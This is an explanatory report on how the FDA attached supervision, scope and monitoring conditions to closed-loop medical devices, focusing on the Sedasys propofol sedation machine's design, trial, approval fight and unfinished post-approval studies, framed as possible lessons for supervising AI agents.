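# Human supervision conditions on autonomous medical devices, and what they suggest for AI agents

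## Closed-loop medical devices and the conditions regulators attach to them

A closed-loop medical device measures a variable in a patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment in response. Some ventilators set their own oxygen level this way, and many people with diabetes wear a pump that doses insulin based on glucose readings. Regulators have mostly allowed such devices on the condition that a human supervises them, their use stays narrow, and the maker reports results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed such conditions on Sedasys, a machine sold from 2014 to 2016 that sedated patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It has also applied them to devices that automate a decision without running a continuous loop, such as defibrillators that determine whether to shock a heart and software that screens eye photographs for disease.

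The same conditions may hold lessons for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions in software or the world with limited human input. Many agents stop at an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses the next action. That person's job is somewhat like that of the clinician beside a closed-loop device.

### How the loop works

In the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance document for manufacturers, the agency divides such a device into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator. A machine that warms a patient has all three. A nurse sets a target of 36.0 °C. The sensor, a temperature probe, reads 35.4 °C. The algorithm subtracts the reading from the target, gets an error of 0.6 °C, and turns that error into an instruction for the actuator, here a heated blanket.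 In the simplest design the heat rises in proportion to the error:

heat output = K × (target − reading)

The designers choose the constant K. As the patient warms, the error shrinks and the device supplies less heat. Warming takes hours if K is too small, but the patient overshoots the target if K is too large, because a body responds late to heat.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical devices. The current text, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), covers only loops whose feedback comes from the patient, so it excludes a blanket that only holds its own water at 38 °C. The commission also warns that the usual ways of validating software can be insufficient to keep risk acceptable across all clinical and physiologic conditions.

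The difficulty comes mostly from the patient. People respond differently to the same dose, and one person's response changes over hours. Another drug, a meal or a change of position can disturb the loop. The sensor often provides only an indirect measure. For example, a device that gives oxygen to newborns may have to rely on a pulse oximeter because continuous blood-gas measurement may not be possible. A working loop can also hide a patient's decline. If a patient's blood pressure is failing and the device keeps increasing the drug that supports it, the monitor shows normal pressure, no alarm sounds, and the clinician can miss a decline that would have been obvious under manual care. The FDA therefore recommends that the display show how much treatment the device is giving and has given.

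Devices differ in how much they do alone. Some only recommend a treatment, such as an insulin dose, and a person decides whether to give it. Others can reduce or stop treatment on their own but cannot increase it, such as an insulin pump that shuts off when glucose runs low. Sedasys was in this middle group. The most autonomous devices can both raise and lower treatment. The direction of control matters for supervision because a machine that can only reduce a sedative will tend to leave the patient too awake when it errs, while one that can also raise the dose can stop the patient's breathing. This reasoning depends on the drug, since with a medicine that maintains blood pressure, the dangerous error is a mistaken reduction.

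### Routes to market and legal tools

The terms the FDA can set depend partly on how a device reaches the market. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, according to its *How to Study and Market Your Device*. Class III devices, which sustain life, are implanted or could pose an unreasonable risk of harm, need premarket approval. This is the most stringent route, and the maker must supply valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For most class II devices, the maker uses the 510(k) route and must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

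A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risks are manageable, the maker can file a De Novo request, and the FDA then places the device in class I or II under general controls, which apply to all devices, sometimes with special controls written for that type. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* says that later makers can use the device as a predicate for their own 510(k)s. A special control therefore binds later competitors as well, whereas a condition in a premarket approval applies to a single product.

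Whatever the regulatory route, the indications for use state which patients and purposes the device is for, and the labeling carries instructions and warnings. The FDA's power over who may use a device comes from section 520(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in govinfo's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. If a device's safety and effectiveness cannot otherwise be reasonably assured, the agency may require a licensed practitioner's authorization for its sale, distribution or use, or set other conditions. Congress limited this power in two ways. The FDA may reserve a device for people with specific training, or for certain facilities, only if it determines that safe and effective use requires this, and it may not exclude someone solely for lacking a specialty board's certification. The FDA therefore probably could not limit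 a device to board-certified anesthesiologists, but it might be able to require training in airway rescue.

eCFR's *Postapproval requirements* gives a long, open-ended list of conditions the FDA can attach to devices with premarket approval. The FDA can restrict use, require prominent warnings, and order continuing evaluation, for which it must state its reason and the number of patients to study. It can withdraw approval if the maker breaches any of these requirements. The FDA's *PMA Postapproval Requirements* adds routine duties. Makers must file annual reports, report deaths and serious injuries, and make a new submission before almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness. If a device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, the FDA can order a surveillance study at any time, and the maker then has 30 days to propose a plan.

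These tools overlap, so they are grouped here by purpose. A supervision condition requires a specified kind of person to operate, watch or stand by while the device works. Required training counts as a supervision condition because it helps define who that person is. A scope limit restricts the patients, procedures, settings or doses for which the device may be used, and usually appears in the indications. A monitoring condition requires data to be collected and reported after approval, often through a post-approval study. One sentence on a label can serve two of these purposes. For example, when the FDA allows a maker to sell only to hospitals with a rescue team on site, it limits the setting and also ensures that someone is there to supervise.

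Limits on a device's scope of use restrict doctors less than they appear to. The device law's *Practice of medicine* section, published on govinfo, preserves a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition. A doctor can therefore go beyond the indications, though the maker may not promote that use. The section also preserves the FDA's power to enforce restrictions on sale, distribution and labeling, but does not list restrictions on use. An agency that wants to enforce a supervision condition therefore has a stronger legal basis when it controls whom the maker may sell to.

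### The 2023 guidance on closed-loop control

The FDA issued its closed-loop guidance on September 29, 2023, after a public workshop in 2015 and a draft in December 2021. The guidance is non-binding, so "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. A device maker may choose another approach that satisfies the law, but in practice it has to persuade the FDA to accept that approach.

Much of the document covers control engineering, but its pages on users start from the concern that automation moves a clinician from acting to watching. The FDA defines automation bias as a tendency to give more belief to information from automation without verifying it, as when a nurse accepts a false temperature reading. It defines complacency as less regular or less vigilant monitoring by people who have come to trust the machine, as when a nurse stops looking at the screen. The agency also lists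 loss of situational awareness, where the user no longer has a full picture of the patient or the device, and skill degradation, where people forget how to make decisions that the machine now makes for them. It concedes that such errors cannot always be predicted until people use the device in realistic conditions, so makers who run clinical studies should record how users respond when faults occur.

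The advice is most concrete on handover between device and user. A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops controlling treatment. For example, if a sensor comes loose from a patient on a drug infusion, the device might continue at a preset rate and alert the user. The user then needs to know how much of the drug the patient has had, how the vital signs have changed, why the mode changed and how to fix the fault. The FDA asks makers to allow for the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, and to verify that users can perform their task. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given by hand, so that the safety limits still hold.

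Other recommendations reduce the number of problems the supervisor has to catch. Makers should consider hard limits on what the device can deliver, including a cap on the total dose that counts drug the body has not yet responded to. A machine that mixes anesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air. The device should also give a warning as it nears the limits of its abilities, for instance when it has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target. A log should record mode switches and clinician interventions so that investigators can review them after an injury.

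The recommendation on human-factors testing, which examines how people actually use a device, goes furthest. When a label tells the user to recognize a developing danger and intervene, the maker should submit test results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk. In effect, the FDA treats the supervisor as a safety component that needs supporting evidence. Test participants should receive the same training as real users, and the scenarios and follow-up surveys should be able to detect complacency and automation bias. Testing is usually simulated, but the agency accepts that some errors may appear only in a clinic.

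The FDA suggests that users experience automation failures, missed warnings and their own complacency in practice sessions during training. It asks makers to consider skill degradation but proposes no schedule for practicing manual control over the years a device is in service. It also says it is making no specific recommendations on machine learning in these devices, and encourages makers to discuss such designs with the agency directly.

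The final guidance differs from the draft mainly on technical points. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, traces several changes to manufacturers' comments, including new device examples and the risk that a sensor's calibration drifts. The FDA lists the 2023 text as final and shows no replacement. However, the guidance cites an older quality-management regulation. A new one, based on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on February 2, 2026, and the FDA has added a cover note telling manufacturers to check it.

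The guidance also relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, which dates from 2007 and was amended in 2013 and 2020. Conformity with such a standard is voluntary unless a regulation incorporates it. A second edition is being developed, according to ISO's project page, *Medical electrical equipment*. The Serbian standards institute's *Medical electrical equipment* gives May 28, 2026 as the date for a committee draft.

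### What makes oversight effective

A supervision condition requires a person to be present, but it does not ensure that the person can prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies four things a supervisor needs to be effective. For example, a nurse watching a sedated patient whose breathing slows needs causal power, meaning some available action that would avert the harm. A nurse whose only options are a broken stop button and a rescue technique they never learned has none. The nurse also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see that danger is close and which action would help. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a dull shift can weaken. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the nurse wants to reduce the risk and has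 no stronger motive against doing so. On this account, a supervisor who lacks any one of the four is not effective, although each comes in degrees and the amount needed depends on the setting.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person can take over when the machine fails or reaches its limits, detect errors the machine has not flagged, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. The last is hard because a supervisor can also do harm by overriding a machine that was right.

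Supervision by a capable, attentive nurse may not improve outcomes if the device almost never fails, or if its failures unfold faster than anyone could respond. Oversight is therefore effective only if the supervisor can notice a failure, understand it and act in time, and outcomes improve as a result.

Reliable systems are harder to supervise. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with such systems because it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. Training that exposes supervisors to system errors can help them spot errors later, though the evidence for such remedies is inconsistent. Holding supervisors accountable, for example by requiring a report after every override, may make them more attentive or may lead them to stop overriding.

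Regulators can influence some of these requirements more easily than others. The FDA can ask for a working stop control, a clear display and a user with particular training, all of which affect the supervisor's causal power and epistemic access. A supervisor's alertness and motives depend much more on the hospital's staffing, workload and incentives, and device approval gives the FDA little control over those.

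## The conditions placed on the Sedasys sedation machine

Sedasys gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative that can take a person from light sedation to unconsciousness and has no reversal drug. The drug's US label limits it to people trained in general anesthesia, which in practice means anesthesiologists and nurse anesthetists, who know how to rescue a patient who stops breathing. When neither was present, a nurse directed by the gastroenterologist usually gave colonoscopy patients a longer-lasting mix of the sedative midazolam and an opioid painkiller. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, designed Sedasys so that the gastroenterologist and nurse could give propofol instead.

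The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the agency's published explanation of its approval, describes the machine, the evidence and the conditions. Most of the conditions stem from the worry that a team without anesthesia training might not cope if the sedation went too deep.

### How the machine controlled the dose

A nurse connected the patient to five monitors. A pulse oximeter measured oxygen in the blood, a capnometer tracked breathing through exhaled carbon dioxide, an electrocardiogram tracked heart activity, and a cuff measured blood pressure. The fifth monitor tested whether the patient was still responsive by prompting them every few minutes, with a spoken request and a vibration, to squeeze a handset. A late or missing squeeze suggested that the sedation was already deep enough, so the machine restricted increases in the drug. If a patient couldn't use the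 handset because of deafness or severe arthritis, the nurse checked their responsiveness and entered the result.

The clinician first entered a maintenance rate of at most 75 micrograms of propofol per kilogram of body weight per minute. The machine calculated a loading dose from that rate, the patient's weight and the drug's labeling, and delivered it over three minutes to establish sedation. It then ran the infusion at the clinician's rate. The clinician could raise the rate later, but had to wait three minutes between increases so that their effects did not build up. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017), in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy*, report two further caps from the Seattle hospital where they used the machine. No single increase could exceed 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the rate could not go above 200.

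To cover a brief painful moment, the clinician could press a button that gave an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram. A lockout prevented another extra dose for 90 seconds. For an 80-kilogram patient, one press delivered 20 milligrams in about 16 seconds. The infusion, at its highest starting rate of 6 milligrams a minute for that patient, took more than three minutes to deliver the same amount.

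The machine also supplied oxygen, at 2 liters a minute by default, 8 liters if the patient's oxygen saturation fell below 96%, and 12 liters at 88% or less. It would not deliver propofol unless oxygen was available.

Sedasys responded to the patient monitors with two levels of alarm. Yellow alarms came early, for instance when oxygen saturation fell to 92%. The machine alerted the team, paused the propofol infusion and restarted it at a lower rate once the reading recovered. Red alarms marked a more dangerous state. If the cause was low oxygen or a pause in breathing, the machine stopped the propofol, and a clinician had to restart it by hand. *An assessment of computer-assisted personalized sedation* (Pambianco, Whitten and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of an early version that also prompted the patient to take a deep breath. Red alarms for heart rate or blood pressure did not change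 the dose. The physician had to assess the patient and decide, because low blood pressure during a colonoscopy can come from a nerve reflex, and reducing the propofol may not be the right treatment in that case.

Sedasys could therefore reduce or stop propofol but could not raise the dose on its own. Even the automatic restart after a yellow alarm stayed below the rate the clinician had chosen. The name "robot anesthesiologist" is inaccurate because an anesthesiologist decides how deep the sedation should be and can take over a patient's breathing, and Sedasys did neither. It also could not deepen sedation ahead of a painful step, which the article *Robotic Anesthesia* gave as a reason its approval was controversial.

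Specialists have disagreed over whether Sedasys was a closed-loop system. Lin and colleagues insist it was not, because only a clinician could increase the dose. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, call it closed-loop while noting the same restriction. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since the machine did use the patient's readings to adjust the dose, but only to lower it. A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, is plainly wrong to say that the FDA approved Sedasys to give propofol "autonomously".

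The sources also conflict on whether a patient's condition could block an extra dose, which matters more for safety. According to the FDA, a clinician could give an extra dose even during a red alarm. If low oxygen or a pause in breathing had set off the alarm, the machine displayed a warning but did not block the dose. The agency calls this "noteworthy" and says that only the 90-second lockout could prevent an extra dose. Lin and colleagues write instead that low oxygen, weak or absent breathing, or an unresponsive patient would prevent extra doses as well as rate increases.

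A design change may explain the difference. The FDA approved modifications to the machine's hardware, firmware and software in June 2014, according to beudamed's *P080009 S001*, a copy of the agency's record, and the Seattle hospital started using Sedasys that September. But the record does not describe the modifications, so Lin and colleagues may have been mistaken. This matters because clinicians used the button often. In the trial that supported approval, they gave at least one extra dose in 77% of Sedasys colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of all the propofol. On the FDA's account, the alarms could not block these doses.

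### The trial behind the approval

Ethicon began with two studies, one in the United States and one in Belgium, with a total of 96 patients. An anesthesiologist attended every procedure and operated the machine for half of the patients. According to the FDA, the results were good enough for the main trial to go ahead with no anesthesiologist present.

That trial ran from March to October 2007 at eight sites and enrolled 1,000 adults having a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, an examination of the esophagus, stomach and upper intestine. The investigators randomly assigned 496 patients to Sedasys and 504 to the usual sedation with midazolam and an opioid. In both groups a nurse with no training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. Each site chose its own doses for the control group, and staff knew which treatment each patient was getting.

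The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%, counting only falls that lasted more than 15 seconds. A patient who spent 40 seconds at 85%, five points below the threshold, would score 5 × 40 = 200.

| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, control | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
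| Mean oxygen-desaturation score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean recovery time, minutes | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The machine did better on the main score in both procedures, but the difference was statistically significant only for colonoscopy (p = 0.004), not for upper endoscopy (p = 0.315). The FDA relied mainly on the colonoscopy results because those patients were sedated longer, which gave problems more time to appear.

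Pauses in breathing were about equally common in the two groups, so preventing them does not explain Sedasys's better results. Part of its advantage may have come from oxygen. The machine raised the flow to 8 or 12 liters a minute when saturation dropped, while the trial's rules required only 2 or more for control patients. A higher flow benefits patients, but a hospital could provide it without a sedation machine.

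Two of the eight sites had much higher scores than the others in both groups. They treated about a fifth of the control patients who had a colonoscopy but accounted for roughly four-fifths of that group's total score. Without those two sites, the means from the FDA's site-by-site figures are about 2 for Sedasys and 22 for the control group. The absolute difference is much smaller, but the FDA found that it was still significant. The result also held when the FDA removed extreme scores, and when it excluded control patients who had received more midazolam in one dose than the drug's label recommends.

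The problem was the depth of sedation. Observers rated each patient on a scale from 5 (awake) to 0. A score of 1 meant that the patient reacted only to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle, which counts as deep sedation. A score of 0 meant no reaction even to that, which is comparable to general anesthesia. Sedasys was meant to keep patients at 2 or above. Twelve Sedasys patients (2.4%) had at least one episode of deeper sedation than intended, compared with five control patients (1.0%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09). But the most severe episodes were also more common with Sedasys, as five Sedasys patients and one control patient reached general anesthesia.

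### The panel's vote, the refusal and the appeal

Ethicon applied for premarket approval in March 2008. On May 28, 2009, an advisory panel of outside experts voted 8 to 2 that the FDA should approve Sedasys with conditions. The panel thought the extra monitoring and automatic oxygen would raise the standard of care, but it was concerned about over-sedation, the small number of study sites, and the control group, because each site sedated those patients in its own way.

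All ten panel members voted to require that one person on the team, with at least a nurse's training, do nothing except watch the machine and manage the patient's airway. They voted 9 to 1 for training that included advanced airway management, and 9 to 0, with one abstention, for a study after approval and a controlled launch. An age limit of 70 passed 6 to 4, but the FDA and Ethicon later replaced it with a limit based on general health. One member proposed excluding upper endoscopy, where the trial had missed its main endpoint, but nobody seconded the motion.

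The FDA did not follow the panel. In February 2010 its device center told Ethicon that the application was not approvable, and in October it issued a formal denial. The center had three concerns:

- The episodes of deeper sedation were a safety problem that argued against letting a wider group of professionals give propofol than the drug's label allowed.
- Ethicon had proposed a training program on handling those episodes, but no clinical study had tested whether the training improved outcomes.
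- A course in advanced airway management would not make up for the lack of training in general anesthesia, and nobody had tested that course in endoscopy units either.

Ethicon appealed. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of a hearing before an expert panel, describes both sides' arguments. The device center called the deeper episodes a "serious safety signal" that would require limiting the machine's use to people trained in general anesthesia, which would have removed most of the reason to buy one. Ethicon replied that the five episodes of general anesthesia were brief, that none of those patients had stopped breathing or lost oxygen, and that the machine's safeguards were designed to prevent that progression.

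Ethicon's point about the five patients is fair but weak as evidence, because five cases without a breathing problem are statistically compatible with a true risk of more than 40% per episode. The safeguards are a better argument, because the machine cut the drug when oxygen or breathing failed, and Sedasys patients had less trouble with oxygen overall.

The two sides also disagreed about the comparison group. The center wanted Sedasys, used by a gastroenterology team, compared with propofol given without the machine by people trained in general anesthesia. It had told the company in a letter quoted by The Hospitalist that without that comparison, "we cannot evaluate the distinct risks" of using the machine. Ethicon answered that midazolam and an opioid were the right comparison because Sedasys would replace them. Ethicon's trial could show whether patients would be better off with Sedasys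 than with the sedation that gastroenterology teams already gave, but not whether those teams using the machine were as safe as the anesthesia professionals whom the propofol label required.

Ethicon argued that the trial had tested the training, since the investigators had been trained beforehand and their patients had done well. But every patient in the Sedasys group had a trained team, so the trial could not separate the effect of the training from that of the machine. It also had too few emergencies to show how well teams would handle one.

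Ethicon withdrew its appeal on November 28, 2011, before the hearing took place, according to a second FDA notice titled *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011). FDAnews reported in *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011) that the agency had agreed to an "expeditious" review of the denial. In February 2012, the FDA sent Ethicon a letter declaring the device approvable. That April, Johnson & Johnson's finance chief told investors that the remaining questions were about user training and follow-up after approval, according to The Pink Sheet's *J&J’s Sedasys Sedation System Now “Approvable,” Though Some Questions Remain*. The FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013, about three years after regulators in Europe and Canada did.

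Ethicon had not run another large trial in the meantime. It had adopted a training program from an independent body, the International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacologists. The program combined an online course with five simulated emergencies. Ethicon had also accepted a requirement for anesthesia backup and agreed to two studies after approval. The FDA still had no clinical evidence that the training worked, but it was now willing to collect that evidence while hospitals used the machine, as long as someone trained in general anesthesia was on site.

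### What the FDA required

The FDA approved Sedasys only for adults in the two healthiest categories anesthesiologists use to grade patients, roughly those who are healthy or have a mild illness. It could be used only for colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, only with propofol, and only for minimal to moderate sedation. Patients with a full stomach, pregnant or breastfeeding women, and people allergic to eggs or soy could not receive it. The trial had also tested Sedasys on 18 patients from the next, sicker category, so the approval covered a slightly narrower range of patients than the trial.

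The FDA imposed two formal restrictions concerning supervision. The first required the person giving the sedation to be trained in how propofol affects the heart and breathing when a machine like Sedasys delivers it. The training had to cover the drug's pharmacology, how to identify high-risk patients, how to recognize deepening sedation and reverse it, how to use a capnometer, and how to manage a blocked airway or weak breathing. The FDA expected this to be more training than gastroenterology teams usually received. It said it did not yet know whether simulation could replace the hands-on experience of an anesthesia resident.

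The second restriction allowed hospitals and clinics to use Sedasys only where a practitioner trained in general anesthesia was "immediately available" for assistance or consultation. The FDA defined this as having an anesthesia professional "available on site to respond to an emergency situation". The definition did not require that person to be in the procedure room or to watch the patient. It also set no response time and no limit on how many rooms one professional could cover. At the Seattle hospital, an anesthesia professional was available in the same building.

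In the trial that supported approval, teams sedated 496 patients with Sedasys without an anesthesiologist present, and none died or needed hospital admission. The FDA required more supervision for the approved use than the trial had, because some of the trial's patients had become more deeply sedated than intended and no clinical data yet showed whether the new training prepared teams to handle this.

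The anesthesia professional down the corridor could help only if the team called for them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this professional had causal power, because they could rescue the patient, but no epistemic access until someone told them a rescue was needed. The nurse beside the machine was therefore the more important supervisor. The panel had agreed unanimously that this person should have no other duties, but the FDA put this in a label warning rather than in the formal restrictions. The warning said that the team member monitoring the patient "should not be involved in the conduct of the procedure".

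To enforce the backup requirement, the FDA expected Ethicon to write it into the contract with every facility that took a machine, and the label would state it too. The agency described both restrictions as limits on sale and distribution, where its legal powers are strongest. But this arrangement made Ethicon responsible for policing its own customers, and the company had little commercial reason to look for violations. The FDA's summary describes no inspections to check whether an anesthesia professional was on site.

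Johnson & Johnson planned a limited introduction starting in 2014, according to its announcement, *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System for Healthy Patients*. This was in line with the controlled launch the panel had asked for.

### The alarm-response study

The requirement for anesthesia backup was meant to be provisional. The FDA ordered two post-approval studies and said their results would determine whether it could remove the requirement. Failure in either study would keep it in place.

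One study tested whether trained teams responded to the machine's alarms in ordinary practice. Before approval, Ethicon had tested with 25 nurses whether users could see the screen, hear the alarms and carry out the main steps, but such a test cannot show how a nurse behaves late in a day of routine colonoscopies. Researchers planned to enroll 866 patients, which would leave 840 if 3% dropped out. They would record in real time every fall in oxygen saturation to 92%, the yellow level, or 85%, the red level, and how the team responded. The team was supposed to check the patient urgently after a yellow alarm and give suitable treatment after a red one.

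The FDA expected teams to respond to every alarm. If a review committee confirmed a single failure to respond, the agency would not lift the restriction.

A rule like this is very hard to pass, even for a good team. Suppose that the study produced 200 alarms, an invented figure, and that the teams answered 99.5% of alarms, with each response independent of the others. The chance that they would answer all 200 is

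0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

They would therefore fail the study about 63% of the time, or about 87% of the time with 400 alarms. To have a 90% chance of passing with 200 alarms, teams could miss no more than about one alarm in 1,900.

The outcome would also depend on the number of alarms. A clinic with sicker patients or a machine that gave more false alarms would have more chances to fail, even if its staff were just as careful. The rule also treated a missed yellow alarm the same as a missed red one, although in both cases the machine had already interrupted the infusion.

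Meeting the strict rule would have proved less than it seems to. If teams missed none of 200 alarms, their true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A limit on the miss rate, with enough alarms to estimate it well, would have been fairer to Ethicon and more informative for the FDA.

### The rescue study

The other study counted rescues, in which an anesthesia professional had to intervene by hand to restore an over-sedated patient's breathing after the gastroenterology team had failed to do so. This was close to the question that mattered, because each of these patients might have come to serious harm without the backup. The FDA wanted 99% confidence that no more than 1 patient in 1,000 would need a rescue, and set enrollment at 7,430 patients.

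The arithmetic starts by supposing that the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the highest the FDA would accept. The chance of seeing no rescues in n patients is then 0.999ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the rate is no higher, n has to be large enough for such a clean result to happen by luck no more than 1% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≈ 4,600

About 4,600 patients would therefore have been enough if nobody needed a rescue. To allow for one rescue, the calculation adds the chance of exactly one:

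0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.01, which gives n ≈ 6,640

The planned enrollment of 7,430 patients is even larger, and it matches a stricter version of the same calculation. That version uses a two-sided 99% interval, which allows only a 0.5% chance of a lucky result. With one rescue among 7,430 patients, the upper end of the interval is almost exactly 1 in 1,000.

Under the study's pass rule, two rescues would keep the restriction in place. After a single rescue, Ethicon would have to analyze the cause and the FDA would review the analysis. The study would fail if the training program was flawed and that flaw caused the rescue, but it could continue if the patient would have needed rescue regardless of the training. Ethicon therefore had a strong interest in the result of its own analysis, which is presumably why the FDA kept the review for itself.

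A study this size would almost certainly have detected an unsafe rescue rate, but it could also have failed a team with a safe one. If the true rate were 1 rescue in 5,000 patients, one-fifth of the FDA's limit, 7,430 patients would produce two or more rescues about 44% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, they would do so about 17% of the time. A team with that lower rate and a 99.5% chance of answering each of its 200 invented alarms would pass both studies less than a third of the time.

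Such strict tests are defensible when the event is a patient who cannot breathe and the backup is already in place. But they meant that Ethicon had to sell and support the machine under the restriction for thousands of procedures, with a substantial chance of never getting the restriction removed even if Sedasys was safe.

The rescue count was also hard to interpret, because backup was required throughout the study and every team knew that help was close by. Some teams might have called for help earlier than they would have alone, which would raise the count and make Sedasys look more dependent on anesthesia professionals than it was. Others might have accepted riskier patients because help was near, so their results would be weak evidence of how they would choose patients without it.

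The FDA approved the study protocols in October and November 2014, according to copies of its records in beudamed's *P080009 S002* and *P080009 S003*. By then, the Seattle hospital was already using Sedasys routinely. Neither study reached the point where its pass rule could lift the restriction. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both as terminated, and the alarm-response study had enrolled 51 of its planned 866 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

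## Three views of what the supervision conditions achieved

Both Sedasys studies ended early, leaving it unclear whether gastroenterology teams needed an anesthesia professional nearby. Without that evidence, people have explained the FDA's conditions in three ways. The safeguard view is that the conditions let doctors use a risky machine before the evidence on it was complete. The FDA's reviewers made this argument, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) supplied much of the reasoning. The protectionism view, common among gastroenterologists, is that the conditions mainly protected anesthesia professionals' income and removed the reason to buy the machine. The design view, held by researchers in psychology, law and technology policy who were mostly writing about other machines, is that a rule naming a human supervisor does not produce oversight, so safety has to come from the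 machine's limits, its permitted uses and its maker's liability.

### The safeguard view

The ASA bases its case on a statement it adopted in 1999 and last amended in October 2024. The statement, reprinted in Ipas' *Clinical Updates in Reproductive Health*, divides sedation into four levels.

| Level | What the patient responds to | Airway | Breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sedation | Normal speech | Unaffected | Unaffected |
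| Moderate sedation | Speech or a light touch | Needs no help | Adequate |
| Deep sedation | Repeated or painful stimulation | May need help | May be inadequate |
| General anesthesia | Nothing, not even pain | Often needs help | Frequently inadequate |

These levels form a continuum, and a clinician cannot always predict how deeply a patient will be sedated. The ASA concludes that anyone giving moderate sedation must be able to rescue a patient who slips into deep sedation, and anyone giving deep sedation must be able to rescue a patient who slips into general anesthesia. Rescue means correcting the weak breathing, low oxygen or low blood pressure and returning the patient to the intended level. The rescuer must be proficient in airway management and advanced life support.

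Propofol raises the requirement because it can change the depth of sedation quickly and has no reversal drug. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2004) recommends that patients on propofol receive the care appropriate to deep sedation even when the aim is moderate sedation. Under the rescue rule, the person giving the drug must therefore be able to manage general anesthesia, which is two levels deeper than the target. The gastroenterology teams Ethicon wanted as customers had no training in managing general anesthesia.

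Five patients in the Sedasys trial reached general anesthesia. At that rate, a clinic that sedated 20 patients a day would have one reach it about every week. All five kept breathing, as Ethicon stressed, but the rescue rule exists for patients who stop breathing. A good average record does not fully answer the argument either, because a team can sedate thousands of patients without trouble and still lack a skill it has almost never needed.

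The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) also warns, in a separate statement, that people outside its profession may not recognize that sedation and anesthesia are a continuum, and so may give general anesthesia by accident. When that happens, a sedation machine can stop the drug, but it cannot open a blocked airway or hold a mask over a patient's face. The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists made that objection when the FDA approved Sedasys, saying that a machine "is not able to prevent or manage loss of consciousness".

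The ASA had made the same objection years earlier, and had also complained about thin safety data and the limits of the machine's oxygen and carbon dioxide measurements, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review. It welcomed the FDA's initial refusal. After the approval, it set up a committee to review the restrictions on the device's use and planned to meet Johnson & Johnson about supervision, training and the follow-up studies, according to *ASA forms ad hoc committee to respond to FDA's approval of SEDASYS* in Becker's ASC Review.

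The ASA's propofol statement calls an anesthesiologist's involvement "optimal" but allows other staff to give the drug when this is not possible. They must be able to rescue a patient who enters general anesthesia, even briefly, and the person monitoring the patient must have no other task. A stricter 2004 joint statement by the ASA and the nurse anesthetists reserved propofol for people trained in general anesthesia.

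The FDA had already applied similar reasoning to a drug. In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the agency to remove the training warning from propofol's label. The agency refused in August 2010, two months before it formally denied Sedasys. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol* (2010), the agency called the warning "warranted and appropriate in light of the significant risks associated with propofol" and judged that those risks justified the extra cost of an anesthesiologist. The gastroenterologists had to show that the warning was no longer needed.

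The drug company Eisai had to meet the same burden with fospropofol, a sedative that the body converts into propofol. Eisai wanted a label without the warning that called for anesthesia training. Rosebraugh (2008), in *Office Director Memo*, explains that the company had not shown that fospropofol differed enough in safety from propofol, which can quickly produce general anesthesia even in small doses. Eisai at first rejected the warning and reached an impasse with the FDA. It then accepted the warning and planned to seek a looser label later. Rosebraugh, who directed the FDA office responsible, recommended approval in December 2008.

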